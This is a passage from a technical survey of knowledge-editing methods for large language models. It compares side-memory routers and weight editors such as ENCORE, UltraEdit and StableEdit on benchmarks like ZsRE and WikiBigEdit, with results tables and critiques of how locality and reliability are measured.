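| ZsRE | Same subject name | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| | Same subject and relation | 0.87 | 0.91 |
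| | Similar meaning | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The meaning-based router uses BGE, a model that turns text into a vector representing its meaning. It wrongly added an edit to 51% of CounterFact's unrelated prompts but only 10% of ZsRE's. CounterFact's unrelated prompts are the same kind of question about a neighboring subject, so they are close to the edit in meaning but contain a different name. In this version of ZsRE, the unrelated prompts are often different questions about the same subject, so matching by name failed on every one of them.

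The third benchmark, MQuAKE-CF, has questions that require several facts and are worded very differently from the stored edits. The meaning-based router made the right decision every time, while the two alternatives did so 63% and 78% of the time. But the test contained no unrelated prompts, so retrieving too much could not lower a router's score.

Zhang and Huang used validation data to choose the best router for each benchmark. No router was best on all three, but a deployed system would receive all these kinds of prompt together. Zhang and Huang suggest using meaning to find candidate edits and a trained classifier to decide whether to reject them. SERAC's results also favor comparing the prompt and the edit more closely. Its classifier's score on the hard questions rose from 92.1% to 98.3% when it read the two together instead of comparing a separate vector for each.

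### Separate adapters or shared ones

Giving each edit its own adapter keeps edits from changing the same parameters, but storage grows in proportion to the number of edits, as it does for a codebook. Sharing adapters among edits keeps storage fixed but allows interference again. MELO is in between, since it gives each cluster of edits its own block, which the edits in that cluster share.

The cost of separation varies enormously with what the editor stores. Apart from SERAC's, these figures are for LLaMA-3-8B at 16 bits per number.

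| Editor | Added for each edit | Shared by all edits |
|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 3 kilobytes | two small networks |
| MEMOIR | 1.8 kilobytes | 117 megabytes |
| HoReN, with full-length keys | 37 kilobytes | none |
| LadderEdit, average at 10,000 edits | 1.9 megabytes | none |
| Full rank-8 adapter | 10.1 megabytes | none |
| ELDER | none | 80 megabytes |

ELDER's 80 megabytes contain about 40 million numbers, or 4,000 per edit after 10,000 edits. A one-token answer needs fewer than 20 bits, so ELDER's poor retention is weak evidence that its shared adapters were full. Interference is the more likely cause. LadderEdit's results also suggest that an adapter's size is a poor guide to the room an edit needs, since most edits still worked after losing seven-eighths of their parameters.

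### Deleting an edit

Separate storage also makes edits reversible. Luo and colleagues showed this by using SoLA to edit a model's answers to five ZsRE questions, then deleting four of the edits. The original model placed the star Nu Cancri in the constellation Hydra, and SoLA corrected this to Cancer. After they deleted that edit's key, the answer went back to Hydra. The other three deleted edits also reverted, and the one left in place still worked.

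The result rests on only five examples, but it follows from the design, because every layer runs unchanged when no key matches. As with MEMOIR's masks, deletion would fail only if a similar edit matched instead. Luo and colleagues describe SoLA as the first editor that can undo edits, but Hartvigsen and colleagues had already noted that GRACE's edits are easy to undo. Removing a line from SERAC's list also undoes an edit.

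Undoing an edit in shared weights is harder. An operator could save each ROME update and subtract it later, but each saved update takes as much space as a rank-1 adapter. Subtracting it also disturbs later edits, because ROME calculated them for a matrix that included the subtracted update. An editor based on recursive least squares could recompute the joint solution without the unwanted edit if it had kept that edit's key and value. ELDER has no single adapter to remove for a given edit.

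Deletion is useful even when the original correction was right, because the fact can change again. If a company replaces its leader twice, SoLA would end up with two keys for the same prompt, both at distance zero, whose adapters give different names. The operator has to delete the older key or have a rule that prefers the newer one.

Rollback restores the original model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The old fact remains in the frozen weights, so anyone who can remove the side memory can recover the fact.

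## ENCORE and UltraEdit: weight editors that survive long sequences

Weight editors try to overwrite the old fact, but ROME and MEMIT could do so reliably for only a few edits in a row. ENCORE and UltraEdit, both from 2025, extend this to 10,000 and 2 million edits respectively. Unlike recursive least squares, neither keeps a record of the keys it has already written, so something else must be limiting the damage from repeated edits.

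### ENCORE: smaller corrections and smaller steps

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit first use gradient descent to find a value v that produces the new answer, then change W so that the key returns v. *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul et al., 2025) identifies a problem in each step.

The first step overfits. Before editing, Llama-3-8B assigned an average probability of 0.49 to correct answers about known facts. After editing, the new answers averaged 0.77 with MEMIT, 0.75 with AlphaEdit and 0.99 with EMMET, a version of ROME that accepts batches. Gradient descent kept raising the new answer's probability long after it had become the model's most likely answer. This makes each correction larger than necessary, and larger corrections do more damage to facts with overlapping keys.

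The second step makes the edited matrices grow. After 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, their norm (the square root of the sum of their squared entries) was twice the original with AlphaEdit and more than 10 times the original with MEMIT. Every layer adds its output to the token's vector, so a layer with a larger matrix has more influence on the final answer. Layer 8's MLP produced about 1% of the combined length of all these outputs before editing, 7% after AlphaEdit and almost 40% after MEMIT. MEMIT's five edited layers together produced 85%. Gupta and colleagues call this "importance hacking". The edits succeed partly because the edited layers' outputs outweigh those of the other layers, and the model loses abilities that depend on the other layers.

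ENCORE is MEMIT with a remedy for each problem. It stops the gradient descent as soon as the new answer is the most probable one after every version of the prompt used in the search. In tests with three editors and three models, this cut the time per edit by 39% to 76%. ENCORE also adds a penalty on the size of the change to W, which turns MEMIT's update into

Ŵ = W + (V₁ − WK₁) K₁ᵀ (C + K₁K₁ᵀ + λI)⁻¹

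The only new term is λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty matters most along directions that ordinary keys rarely use. If C is 0.01 along one of them, the inverse without the penalty can multiply a small key component by almost 100. Setting λ = 1 reduces that factor to less than 1.

In a long sequence of edits, W has to be the matrix left by the previous batch, or each update would discard the earlier edits. The penalty therefore limits the size of each step, while RLSEdit's penalty limits the total distance from the original weights.

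Gupta and colleagues made 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100. The scores are percentages.

| Editor | Edited prompts | Rephrased prompts | Neighboring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 |
| MEMIT with early stopping | 65.8 | 57.6 | 50.3 |
| MEMIT with the norm penalty | 85.7 | 77.1 | 58.5 |
| ENCORE (both changes) | 88.8 | 78.2 | 60.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.7 | 63.4 | 52.9 |
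| AlphaEdit with early stopping | 88.4 | 82.1 | 56.5 |

MEMIT ended at the level of random guessing. ENCORE wrote the same facts to the same five layers, in batches of the same size, and kept most of them. MEMIT therefore didn't fail because those layers lacked capacity. ENCORE also preserved the model's average score on six language tasks, including MMLU, through all 10,000 edits.

The score on neighboring facts is less reassuring, because it is only 10 points above guessing and the main results include no score for the unedited model to compare it with. The gains also depend on the model. On GPT2-XL, ENCORE scored 74.6 overall and MEMIT scored 74.2.

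### How UltraEdit computes an update

UltraEdit, from Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraEdit*, skips the search for a target value. For each edit, it runs the model once forward and once backward. At every matrix it edits, it records two vectors at the position of the answer:

- h, the vector that enters the matrix, which earlier formulas call the key
- g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output (moving the output against g makes the new answer more likely)

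UltraEdit then normalizes both vectors. For every entry of h and g, it keeps a running mean μ and a running standard deviation σ over all edits so far, and it computes

h̃ = (h − μₕ) / σₕ and g̃ = (g − μ_g) / σ_g

Suppose gradients have two entries. Across past edits, the first has averaged 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and the second has averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 0.01. Normalization turns a new gradient of (6, 0.02) into (1, 2). The first entry was originally 300 times as large as the second, but most of it was common to all edits. Subtracting the mean removes this common part, which would otherwise push the weights in the same direction every time.

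The change that UltraEdit wants in the matrix's output is

v = −η ‖h̃‖² g̃

where η is a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. UltraEdit handles 100 edits per turn in the paper's experiments. If the columns of H and V are the 100 keys and the 100 desired changes, the update D makes ‖DH − V‖² + ‖D‖² as small as possible:

D = V Hᵀ (H Hᵀ + I)⁻¹

This is ridge regression, or least squares with a penalty on the size of the solution. For a single edit, the output for its own key changes by v‖h‖² / (‖h‖² + 1), so a key of length 3 gets 90% of the desired change.

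UltraEdit takes only one step in a helpful direction, so these formulas don't guarantee that the model will give the new answer afterward. Taking a single step also makes it fast. Gu and colleagues report that it edits more than seven times faster than the previous leading method and can edit a 7-billion-parameter model on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

It is less obvious why old knowledge survives. UltraEdit's formula resembles MEMIT's with the identity matrix in place of C. Gu and colleagues justify this by arguing that normalization makes the keys vary equally in all directions, so C is close to the identity. But the regression uses the raw keys, and normalizing each entry separately would not remove correlations between entries anyway. The formula also has no term for the keys of earlier turns.

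### From 20,000 edits to 2 million

Gu and colleagues tested UltraEdit on four collections of short facts. FEVER contains claims to judge as true or false, and WikiBigEdit contains real changes to the database Wikidata. For UltraEditBench, they had GPT-4o-mini write questions from more than 2 million Wikidata facts. These are the percentages for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct.

| Data set | Edits | Edited prompts | Rephrased prompts | Unrelated prompts |
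|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 0 | 36.8 | 35.8 | 38.9 |
| | 20,000 | 90.1 | 87.4 | 49.5 |
| | 100,000 | 87.8 | 85.5 | 46.7 |
| FEVER | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| | 20,000 | 95.4 | 91.9 | 67.1 |
| | 100,000 | 97.2 | 94.6 | 68.6 |
| UltraEditBench | 0 | 27.3 | 26.4 | 27.2 |
| | 20,000 | 85.7 | 81.3 | 68.7 |
| | 2,000,000 | 83.5 | 79.1 | 78.1 |
| WikiBigEdit | 0 | 24.9 | 35.5 | 38.9 |
| | 17,000 | 79.6 | 73.5 | 48.5 |
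| | 500,000 | 69.0 | 63.6 | 52.3 |

MEMIT scored 0.1% after the same 20,000 ZsRE edits, also in batches of 100. On LLaMA-3, UltraEdit spreads its ZsRE edits over 12 matrices, all in the first half of the MLP (the matrix U in the earlier formula, which LLaMA splits in two). Their inputs have 4,096 entries, so each matrix can have at most 4,096 linearly independent keys, or 49,152 across all 12. UltraEdit made more edits than that with little loss, as one would expect if the right word only has to outscore the others.

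The last column shows the percentage of correct answers to questions that the edits were not supposed to affect, and it rises. On UltraEditBench, it went from 27.2% to 78.1%. The model had probably learned what kind of answer fits these questions and which answers are common. Some of the 2 million edits may also have contained the facts needed to answer the "unrelated" questions.

The same learning must explain part of the success on edited questions. After 20,000 UltraEditBench edits, the model scored 85.7% on edited questions and 68.7% on unrelated ones, so only about 17 points clearly depend on the individual edits. A score of 83.5% after 2 million edits therefore doesn't mean the weights hold 1.67 million separate new facts.

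FEVER gives clearer evidence of storage. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that editing tests usually assign FEVER's true-or-false labels at random. A model that had learned only the form of the answer would get about half of them right, but UltraEdit got 97.2% right after 100,000 edits.

Scores are much lower when the model writes its own answer. Gu and colleagues had another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, judge the edited model's free-form answers to the ZsRE questions. UltraEdit scored 52.9% on LLaMA-3 and 24.5% on Mistral-7B, compared with 90.1% and 85.3% under the usual scoring. AlphaEdit scored higher than UltraEdit on LLaMA-3 in this test, at 58.5%.

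### What happens without normalization

Gu and colleagues also removed parts of UltraEdit and made 20,000 ZsRE edits with each version. The results are averages over GPT-J, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. The last row averages the paper's scores for these models before editing.

| Version | Edited prompts | Rephrased prompts | Unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full UltraEdit | 84.47 | 80.19 | 41.31 |
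| No normalization | 36.15 | 35.25 | 38.14 |
| Mean and deviation not updated | 1.11 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| No editing at all | 36.15 | 35.27 | 38.11 |

Without normalization, the score fell from 84.5 to 36.2, which is almost exactly what the unedited models scored, so the edits seem to have had no effect. The paper instead treats the drop as evidence that normalization prevents a collapse.

The likely reason is that raw gradients are tiny. Ma and colleagues found that the gradients' variance was typically between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ even in the direction where it was largest, so the standard deviation was typically at most about 0.01. Normalization raises the standard deviation of each entry to about 1. Without it, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ hardly moves the weights. To test whether normalization prevents interference, researchers would have to raise the learning rate until the unnormalized edits worked.

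Freezing the mean and deviation caused a collapse that also destroyed the answers to unrelated questions. Gradients change as the model changes. If they grow while the deviation σ stays at its early value, the updates grow too and change the model further. UltraEdit's stability therefore seems to depend on updating σ continually.

In another of these tests, which bears on saturation, Gu and colleagues normalized only a randomly chosen quarter of the edited matrices, and the score on edited prompts was still 77.4. If the other matrices barely changed, as the first test suggests, then a quarter of the usual matrices were enough to hold most of the 20,000 edits.

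### Why early edits can help later ones

Ma and colleagues (ICML 2026) call this continually updated scaling "lifelong normalization". They noticed that RLEdit, another weight editor that keeps working after many edits, also uses it. RLEdit trains a second network to produce its updates.

They then made 20,000 edits to Llama-3-8B and scored the last 10,000. In a separate run, they made only those 10,000 edits, starting from the unedited model. The later edits scored better when the earlier ones had come first. If the earlier edits had been using up limited capacity, the later ones should have scored worse.

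Their explanation is that each turn supplies more samples for estimating the mean and spread of the gradients. Better estimates lead to better-scaled updates, which change the model less abruptly and so make the next turn's gradients easier to predict. Early edits may also help by teaching the model the form of the answers.

The main theorem divides each update into a part caused by error in the estimated mean and a part specific to the edits. It has three conclusions:

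- The part caused by the error shrinks as the estimate improves.
- The expected squared norm of an update stays below a fixed limit.
- For unrelated edits, the expected inner product of two updates approaches zero, so the updates are nearly orthogonal on average. (The inner product multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results.)

If updates are orthogonal and equal in size, drift grows with the square root of the number of updates, the same way interference from independent overlaps does. Making 2 million edits takes 20,000 turns, after which the weights would have moved about 141 times the size of one update, compared with 20,000 times if every update pointed the same way.

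Orthogonal updates can still damage old edits. Suppose two edits have the same key, (1, 0). The first adds (1, 0) to the output for that key, and the second adds (0, 1). The two update matrices have no nonzero entry in common, so their inner product is zero, but the second edit has changed the first edit's output from (1, 0) to (1, 1). Whether the model still gives the first edit's answer depends on how far that answer's score was ahead of the others. The theorem therefore limits how interference builds up over many turns but doesn't guarantee that any particular edit is safe.

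Measurements agree with the theorem. On GPT-J, Ma and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between consecutive updates stayed close to zero with UltraEdit but was far from zero with ordinary fine-tuning. On Llama-3-8B, UltraEdit's updates stayed bounded in size, while AlphaEdit's grew steadily.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof assumes all edits are independent draws from one fixed distribution, but real corrections often come in clusters, for example when a new government takes office. The proof also assumes that gradients are bounded and change smoothly with the weights, that their variance is nonzero and bounded in every direction, and that a few other quantities have finite fourth moments.

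The strongest assumption is that the distribution of gradients stabilizes, with changes between turns that shrink faster than 1/t after t turns. This comes close to assuming the stability that the theorem is meant to explain. Small updates do imply small changes in the gradients, but the theorem shows only that updates stay bounded, and bounded updates could keep changing the gradients forever.

Ma and colleagues support the assumption by showing that their running estimates change less and less. This is weak evidence, because with turns of equal size, a running mean moves at turn t by only 1/t of the gap between the newest batch's mean and the old mean. Its movements shrink as long as that gap stays bounded, even if the gradients never stabilize.

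### StableEdit

*More Edits, More Stable* also introduces StableEdit, which changes UltraEdit in two ways. It first makes warm-up edits, 2,000 before a standard run and 20,000 before a very long one, so that the estimates are reliable when the real edits begin. It also whitens the gradients fully instead of scaling each entry separately.

After 20,000 WikiBigEdit edits to Mistral-7B, StableEdit scored 78.9% on the edited prompts. It scored 77.0% without the warm-up and 75.1% without full whitening. The warm-up questions don't have to resemble the real edits. When Ma and colleagues replaced them with medical questions, Mistral's scores on ZsRE and FEVER changed by an average of only 0.43 points. StableEdit takes 0.10 seconds per edit on Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.07 for UltraEdit and 6.02 for AlphaEdit.

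StableEdit usually beats UltraEdit. After 20,000 edits, it scored 88.9% against UltraEdit's 85.7% on UltraEditBench with Llama-3-8B, but 80.4% against 82.0% on ZsRE with Qwen2.5-7B. The two editors change different matrices, which could explain some of these differences.

### Is the fall on WikiBigEdit saturation?

UltraEdit's score on WikiBigEdit fell from 79.6% after 17,000 edits to 69.0% after 500,000. Of the results for ENCORE and UltraEdit, this decline looks most like an editor running out of capacity.

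That is unlikely, given the size of the memory. The 12 edited matrices contain about 705 million numbers, or 1,400 for each of the 500,000 edits. In the UltraEditBench run, the same 12 matrices took four times as many edits, and the score fell by only 2.2 points. The comparison is imperfect because success on UltraEditBench depends so much on learning the form of the answers.

After the same 500,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, StableEdit scored 72.4% while changing only seven matrices, which contain about 42% fewer numbers than UltraEdit's 12. A shortage of parameters should have hurt StableEdit more than UltraEdit. However, StableEdit's matrices take longer keys, with 14,336 entries, so its edits may be easier to tell apart.

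On Qwen2.5-7B, UltraEdit's scores dropped sharply between 400,000 and 500,000 edits, while StableEdit's stayed much steadier. The drop looks more like a result of unstable updates than of saturation, which should make both decline gradually.

Interference could explain the whole decline on Llama-3-8B. An edit from the first turn is followed by about 5,000 later updates in the 500,000-edit run and about 170 in the 17,000-edit run, and UltraEdit does nothing to protect its key. The facts also differ between the two runs, and the longer list may be harder. It may also include facts that changed more than once, in which case a later edit should replace an earlier one. Scoring the same 17,000 edits in both runs would show how much the model forgot, and training on all 500,000 facts jointly would show how much of that forgetting was due to limited capacity. Neither paper reports either test.

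### Two meanings of locality

Fang and colleagues, who developed HoReN, give a much less favorable picture of UltraEdit. They tested it and AlphaEdit on LLaMA-3.1-8B with ZsRE edits.

| Edits | UltraEdit reliability | UltraEdit locality | AlphaEdit reliability | AlphaEdit locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| 2,000 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
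| 5,000 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.02 |

The reliability scores agree well with those from Gu and colleagues, but the locality scores can't be compared directly. Fang and colleagues measure agreement with the original model, so an unedited model scores 1.00. Gu and colleagues, like Ma and colleagues, measure agreement with the data set's reference answers, and unedited LLaMA-3-8B scores 38.9% on ZsRE by that measure. A score of 49.5% after 20,000 edits therefore looks like an improvement, even though many of the model's answers may have changed.

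In Gu and colleagues' own results on UltraEditBench, the share of unrelated questions answered correctly rose by 51 points after 2 million edits. At least about 51% of those answers must therefore have changed, so locality in the stricter sense, the share of unrelated answers left unchanged, was at most about 0.49. Many of the changes were improvements, but an operator who wanted to correct particular facts and leave everything else alone would not have got that result.

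Neither measure is comparable with ENCORE's neighborhood score, which comes from CounterFact's questions about similar subjects.

More than half of UltraEdit's loss of locality in the table came within the first 100 edits. A change in answer style might produce that pattern, but gradual interference would not. If the edited model answers "Paris" where it used to write a full sentence, a token-by-token comparison counts this as a change. The loss also depends on the model. After 1,000 edits, Fang and colleagues measured UltraEdit's locality at 0.89 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.93 on SEA-LION-32B.

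### AlphaEdit's collapse

AlphaEdit takes a sample of existing knowledge and removes from each update the directions that the sample's keys use, so the outputs for those keys hardly change. It failed abruptly between 2,000 and 5,000 edits, on both edited and unrelated prompts. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the fixed sample, which can't include directions that matter only because of later edits.

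The number of updates seems to matter more than the number of facts. Fang and colleagues define sequential editing as one edit per step, which would make 5,000 edits 5,000 updates. When Gu and colleagues made 20,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-3-8B in batches of 100, AlphaEdit went through only 200 updates and still scored 74.3% on the edited prompts. The two studies used closely related but different models and scored the edits differently. Even so, if a matrix had run out of room after 5,000 single edits, it could not have held 20,000 facts added in batches.

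### What the long runs leave untested

UltraEdit's runs of 20,000 to 2 million edits all used batches of 100, so they don't show how well it would handle corrections that arrive one at a time. Its formulas give no update for a first edit made alone, because the mean of a single gradient is the gradient itself and the normalized gradient is therefore zero. An operator would have to collect several corrections first or start with a warm-up.

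The tests of general ability also cover only the shorter editing runs. Gu and colleagues found that after 20,000 ZsRE edits, LLaMA-3-8B's scores had barely changed on MMLU and two other language tests and had improved on a fourth. Ma and colleagues tested UltraEdit on five language tasks over as many as 30,000 edits, and scores stayed largely stable. Neither group tested these abilities after 500,000 or 2 million edits, so the longest runs show only that the model still answers short factual questions.

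## WikiBigEdit: real edits, similar facts and two-step questions

ZsRE's unrelated questions have almost nothing in common with its edits, and none of its questions requires two edits at once. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) introduced WikiBigEdit, a benchmark that tests editors on similar facts and on questions that require two edits. Its 506,035 question-answer pairs come from five months of changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts. It is hard for side memories because the router has to separate similar facts, and many routers supply only one edit per prompt.

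### How a database change becomes a test

Wikidata stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Norway, capital, Oslo). Thede and colleagues compared snapshots of the database over eight periods between February and July 2024 and kept the triples that were new or had changed. They removed cases in which one subject and relation had several objects, then had GPT-3.5 write a question for each remaining triple. Each period contains between 26,790 and 121,754 edits.

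The benchmark tests the edits with four other kinds of question:

- a rephrasing of the edited question
- a "persona" version, which asks the same thing in the voice of, for example, a pirate or a philosopher
- a locality question about a similar fact
- a two-step question, which combines two edits without naming the item that links them

Two-step questions are rare, because only about 3.9% of the changed triples could form such pairs.

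The database changes are real, but many are old facts that someone had only just entered. For example, one question is about the doctoral advisor of Omar Khayyám, who died in the twelfth century.

The main comparison used five models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral, Gemma and xGen. Before editing, the models' average accuracy was 45%, even though 82% of the questions were unsolved. This is probably because the accuracy score gives partial credit for each correct token, as in many editing tests. A method's gain over the unedited model is therefore more informative than its raw score.

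### How quickly the specialized editors fail

Thede and colleagues made the first period's edits to Llama-2-7B with several editors. Accuracy fell almost to zero within about 250 edits with ROME, a variant called R-ROME, and MEMIT. WISE matched a retrieval system for the first few hundred edits, but within 10,000 edits its accuracy had fallen to that of the unedited model. By the end of the first period, WISE had also lost its gains on Llama-3 and Mistral.

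They also varied MEMIT's batch size. When MEMIT inserted the first 10,000 edits in one joint update, the model did not collapse, but it scored lower than before editing. With batches of 1,000 or 5,000, the first batch succeeded, but later batches made the model collapse.

The joint update of 10,000 facts may have failed because the weights couldn't hold that many, or because MEMIT's formula, which gives up accuracy on new facts to protect old ones, balanced the two badly. Gu and colleagues used UltraEdit to make 17,000 WikiBigEdit edits to LLaMA-3-8B, and the model then scored 79.6% on them. They used a different model and edited more matrices, so their result doesn't show how much MEMIT's five matrices could hold.

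HoReN's codebook did much better than WISE on these facts. After 1,000 edits to a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Fang and colleagues measured reliability of 0.96 for HoReN, 0.63 for GRACE, 0.58 for REPAIR and 0.47 for WISE. Generalization was 0.79 for HoReN, 0.54 for REPAIR, 0.38 for WISE and 0.07 for GRACE.

### Retrieval and merged fine-tuning

Thede and colleagues compared the editors with two general methods. The first is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, which stores every edited question and answer as text. A separate language model turns each question into a vector. For a new prompt, the system finds the two stored questions with the most similar vectors and puts them and their answers before the prompt. RAG is also a side memory, but its router has no threshold, so it adds two edits to every prompt.

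The second method trains a rank-4 LoRA adapter on each period's edits, going through them ten times. In the plain version, the same adapter continues training from one period to the next. In the merged version, the system adds a quarter of the adapter's change to the model's weights after each period:

W_new = 0.75 W_old + 0.25 W_trained = W_old + 0.25 (W_trained − W_old)

The next period starts from W_new. Merged LoRA therefore edits the weights in small steps, as ENCORE does. When the researchers added half of each change instead of a quarter, the model learned more at first but lost more over time.

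This table shows the paper's results in percent, averaged over the five models. The scores measure how well the models answered each period's questions right after receiving that period's edits.

| Method | Edited questions | Rephrased | Persona | Two-step | Similar facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 45.4 | 43.3 | 37.7 | 40.1 | 45.0 |
| Retrieval | 97.1 | 84.3 | 72.6 | 48.6 | 54.1 |
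| Plain LoRA | 52.8 | 47.2 | 39.2 | 36.7 | 37.7 |
| Merged LoRA | 63.3 | 58.3 | 53.2 | 47.4 | 55.7 |

Retrieval is nearly perfect on the edited questions because the store contains those exact questions. The paper's text gives lower figures for the other wordings, 78.6% on rephrasings and 66.2% on personas. Those figures may include questions from earlier periods, where retrieval is worse.

Each time a large batch of edits entered the store, accuracy fell on rephrased and persona questions from earlier periods, even though the stored text of the older edits never changed. Accuracy on the exact questions held up. The prompt has room for only two entries, so as the store grows, the relevant one is more likely to be left out, and the side memory can seem to have lost an edit it still contains.

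Retrieval also roughly doubles the time for each pass through the model, because of the search and the longer prompt, whereas the LoRA methods add almost no time. In a smaller test, retrieving more entries improved the scores on rephrased, persona and two-step questions, but a pass with 100 entries took three times as long as a pass with one.

Plain LoRA did well for about the first 100,000 edits, then merged LoRA overtook it. Training on new periods improved merged LoRA's scores on some earlier periods. A larger adapter (rank 64) was unstable and broke the Mistral model.

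Thede and colleagues conclude that simple fine-tuning matches or beats specialized editors at this scale. That holds for the editors they tested, but the conditions favored LoRA. It trained on tens of thousands of edits together, while ROME, MEMIT and WISE received them one at a time. The later UltraEdit gained more on the edited questions than merged LoRA did, even over 500,000 edits.

Merged LoRA's gain also overstates how many facts it stored. Accuracy rose by 18 points on the edited questions and by 11 points on the similar facts, which the edits were not supposed to affect. Only the difference, about 7 points, clearly depends on the individual edits, compared with about 43 points for retrieval. The rest may come from learning the style of the answers, though some could be new knowledge, since the researchers drew some of the similar facts from the changed triples.

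### Questions about similar facts

WikiBigEdit tests locality with a question about a fact that has a similar subject and relation but a different object, whereas ZsRE uses an unrelated question. For instance, an edit about the color of Turnberry Lighthouse might come with a question about the color of another lighthouse. That question would share most of its words with the one about Turnberry and have the same kind of answer, but the edit should leave its answer unchanged.

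Fang and colleagues compared HoReN with AlphaEdit on these questions, using LLaMA-3.1-8B. Here locality means agreement with the original model.

| Edits | HoReN reliability | HoReN generalization | HoReN locality | AlphaEdit reliability | AlphaEdit generalization | AlphaEdit locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
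| 3,000 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.17 |

On the same model, HoReN's locality was 0.99 after 1,000 ZsRE edits, but after only 500 WikiBigEdit edits, at least 32% of the locality questions must have wrongly matched a codebook entry.

Most of this loss was already present at 500 edits, and increasing the number to 3,000 lowered locality by only another 0.05. This is probably because each locality question tends to match its own neighboring edit, which happens as soon as that edit enters the codebook, however few other entries there are. A stricter threshold would reject some of these questions, but it would also reject rephrasings, and HoReN already generalizes less well here than on ZsRE.

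Fang and colleagues attribute the false matches to the benchmark's prompts, which they describe as longer and less clearly structured than ZsRE's. But GPT-3.5 wrote each question from a single triple, and a question and its answer together average only about 14 tokens. The similarity of the locality questions to the edited facts seems a better explanation.

WISE has the same weakness. Gu and colleagues tested it with 20,000 ZsRE edits and 17,000 WikiBigEdit edits. They measured the percentage of locality questions the model answered correctly, so their results have to be compared with the unedited model's.

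| Model | ZsRE, unedited | ZsRE, WISE | WikiBigEdit, unedited | WikiBigEdit, WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 27.3 | 26.8 | 32.6 | 30.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.1 | 46.1 | 41.6 | 11.6 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 38.9 | 37.4 | 38.9 | 28.9 |

On ZsRE, WISE barely affected these answers. On WikiBigEdit, the router must have sent many questions about similar facts to the side matrix, which often gave wrong answers. The drop was largest on Mistral, where WISE scored less than a third of the unedited model's score.

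Keeping the weights frozen still helps, since HoReN preserved more than twice as many neighboring answers as AlphaEdit. But the near-perfect locality of side memories on ZsRE depends heavily on how much that dataset's questions differ from the edits.

### Why retrieval fails on two-step questions

One two-step question combines the triples (podcast, named after, iPod) and (iPod, manufacturer, Apple). It might ask which company makes the product that podcasts are named after. Both facts are among the edits, so if an editor has stored them fully, the model should be able to answer "Apple".

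The question mentions podcasts but not the iPod, so its vector may be close to that of the stored question about the podcast's name. It has less in common with the one about the iPod's maker. Thede and colleagues found that retrieval returned the first fact less than half the time, the second even less often, and both in about 10% of cases.

Even with both facts in the prompt, the models did about as well as with only the first. Thede and colleagues suggest that the models had no training in combining retrieved facts. The test also allowed only one search per question. A system that first worked out "iPod" could then search for that name, which would remove the main obstacle to finding the second fact. The five models are from 2023 and 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how well newer models would combine the facts.

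HoReN and MEMOIR are more limited because each uses at most one stored edit per prompt. Fang and colleagues leave reasoning across several edits to future work.

Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues report that MEMOIR beat all the other editors they tried on RippleEdits, a benchmark of questions that follow from an edit. Editing can leave a model worse at such questions than it was before, so only a comparison with the unedited model's score could show whether MEMOIR's edits helped.

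### Do facts stored in the weights combine?

Facts written into the weights should plausibly help with two-step questions, because they are available wherever the model needs them, without a router having to recognize the question first. For example, when a model processes the word "podcast", one layer might supply "iPod" and a later layer might then use it to look up "Apple".

Gu and colleagues tested this on WikiBigEdit after 17,000 edits. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

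| Model | Two-step, unedited | Two-step, WISE | Two-step, AlphaEdit | Two-step, UltraEdit | Similar facts, unedited | Similar facts, UltraEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 21.8 | 21.0 | 0.1 | 29.3 | 32.6 | 37.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 29.9 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 41.6 | 46.1 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 26.4 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 35.6 | 38.9 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.1 | not reported | 0.2 | 32.7 | 34.5 | 45.1 |

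On LLaMA-3, UltraEdit scored 35.6% and WISE 21.2%, which seems at first to favor storing facts in the weights. UltraEdit also did better than no editing on all four models it was tested on, while WISE did worse than no editing on all three of its models.

Storing edits in the weights is not enough for a model to answer two-step questions correctly. On LLaMA-3, AlphaEdit scored 63.2% on the edited questions but almost zero on the two-step questions. The unedited model scored 26.4% on the two-step questions, so the edits evidently ruined answers that the model had previously got right.

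UltraEdit's gains are also hard to attribute to reasoning. Its two-step scores rose by 6 to 11 points, but its scores on similar facts, which don't require combining edits, also rose by 4 to 11 points. On LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5 the two gains were almost the same. Both scores would rise in this way if UltraEdit had mainly made the models more likely to give the right kind of answer.

Retrieval and merged LoRA follow the same pattern in the study by Thede and colleagues. Retrieval raised accuracy by 8 points on two-step questions and 9 on similar facts, and merged LoRA raised it by 7 and 11. All three methods gained about 8 points on two-step questions, whether the facts were in the prompt or in the weights.

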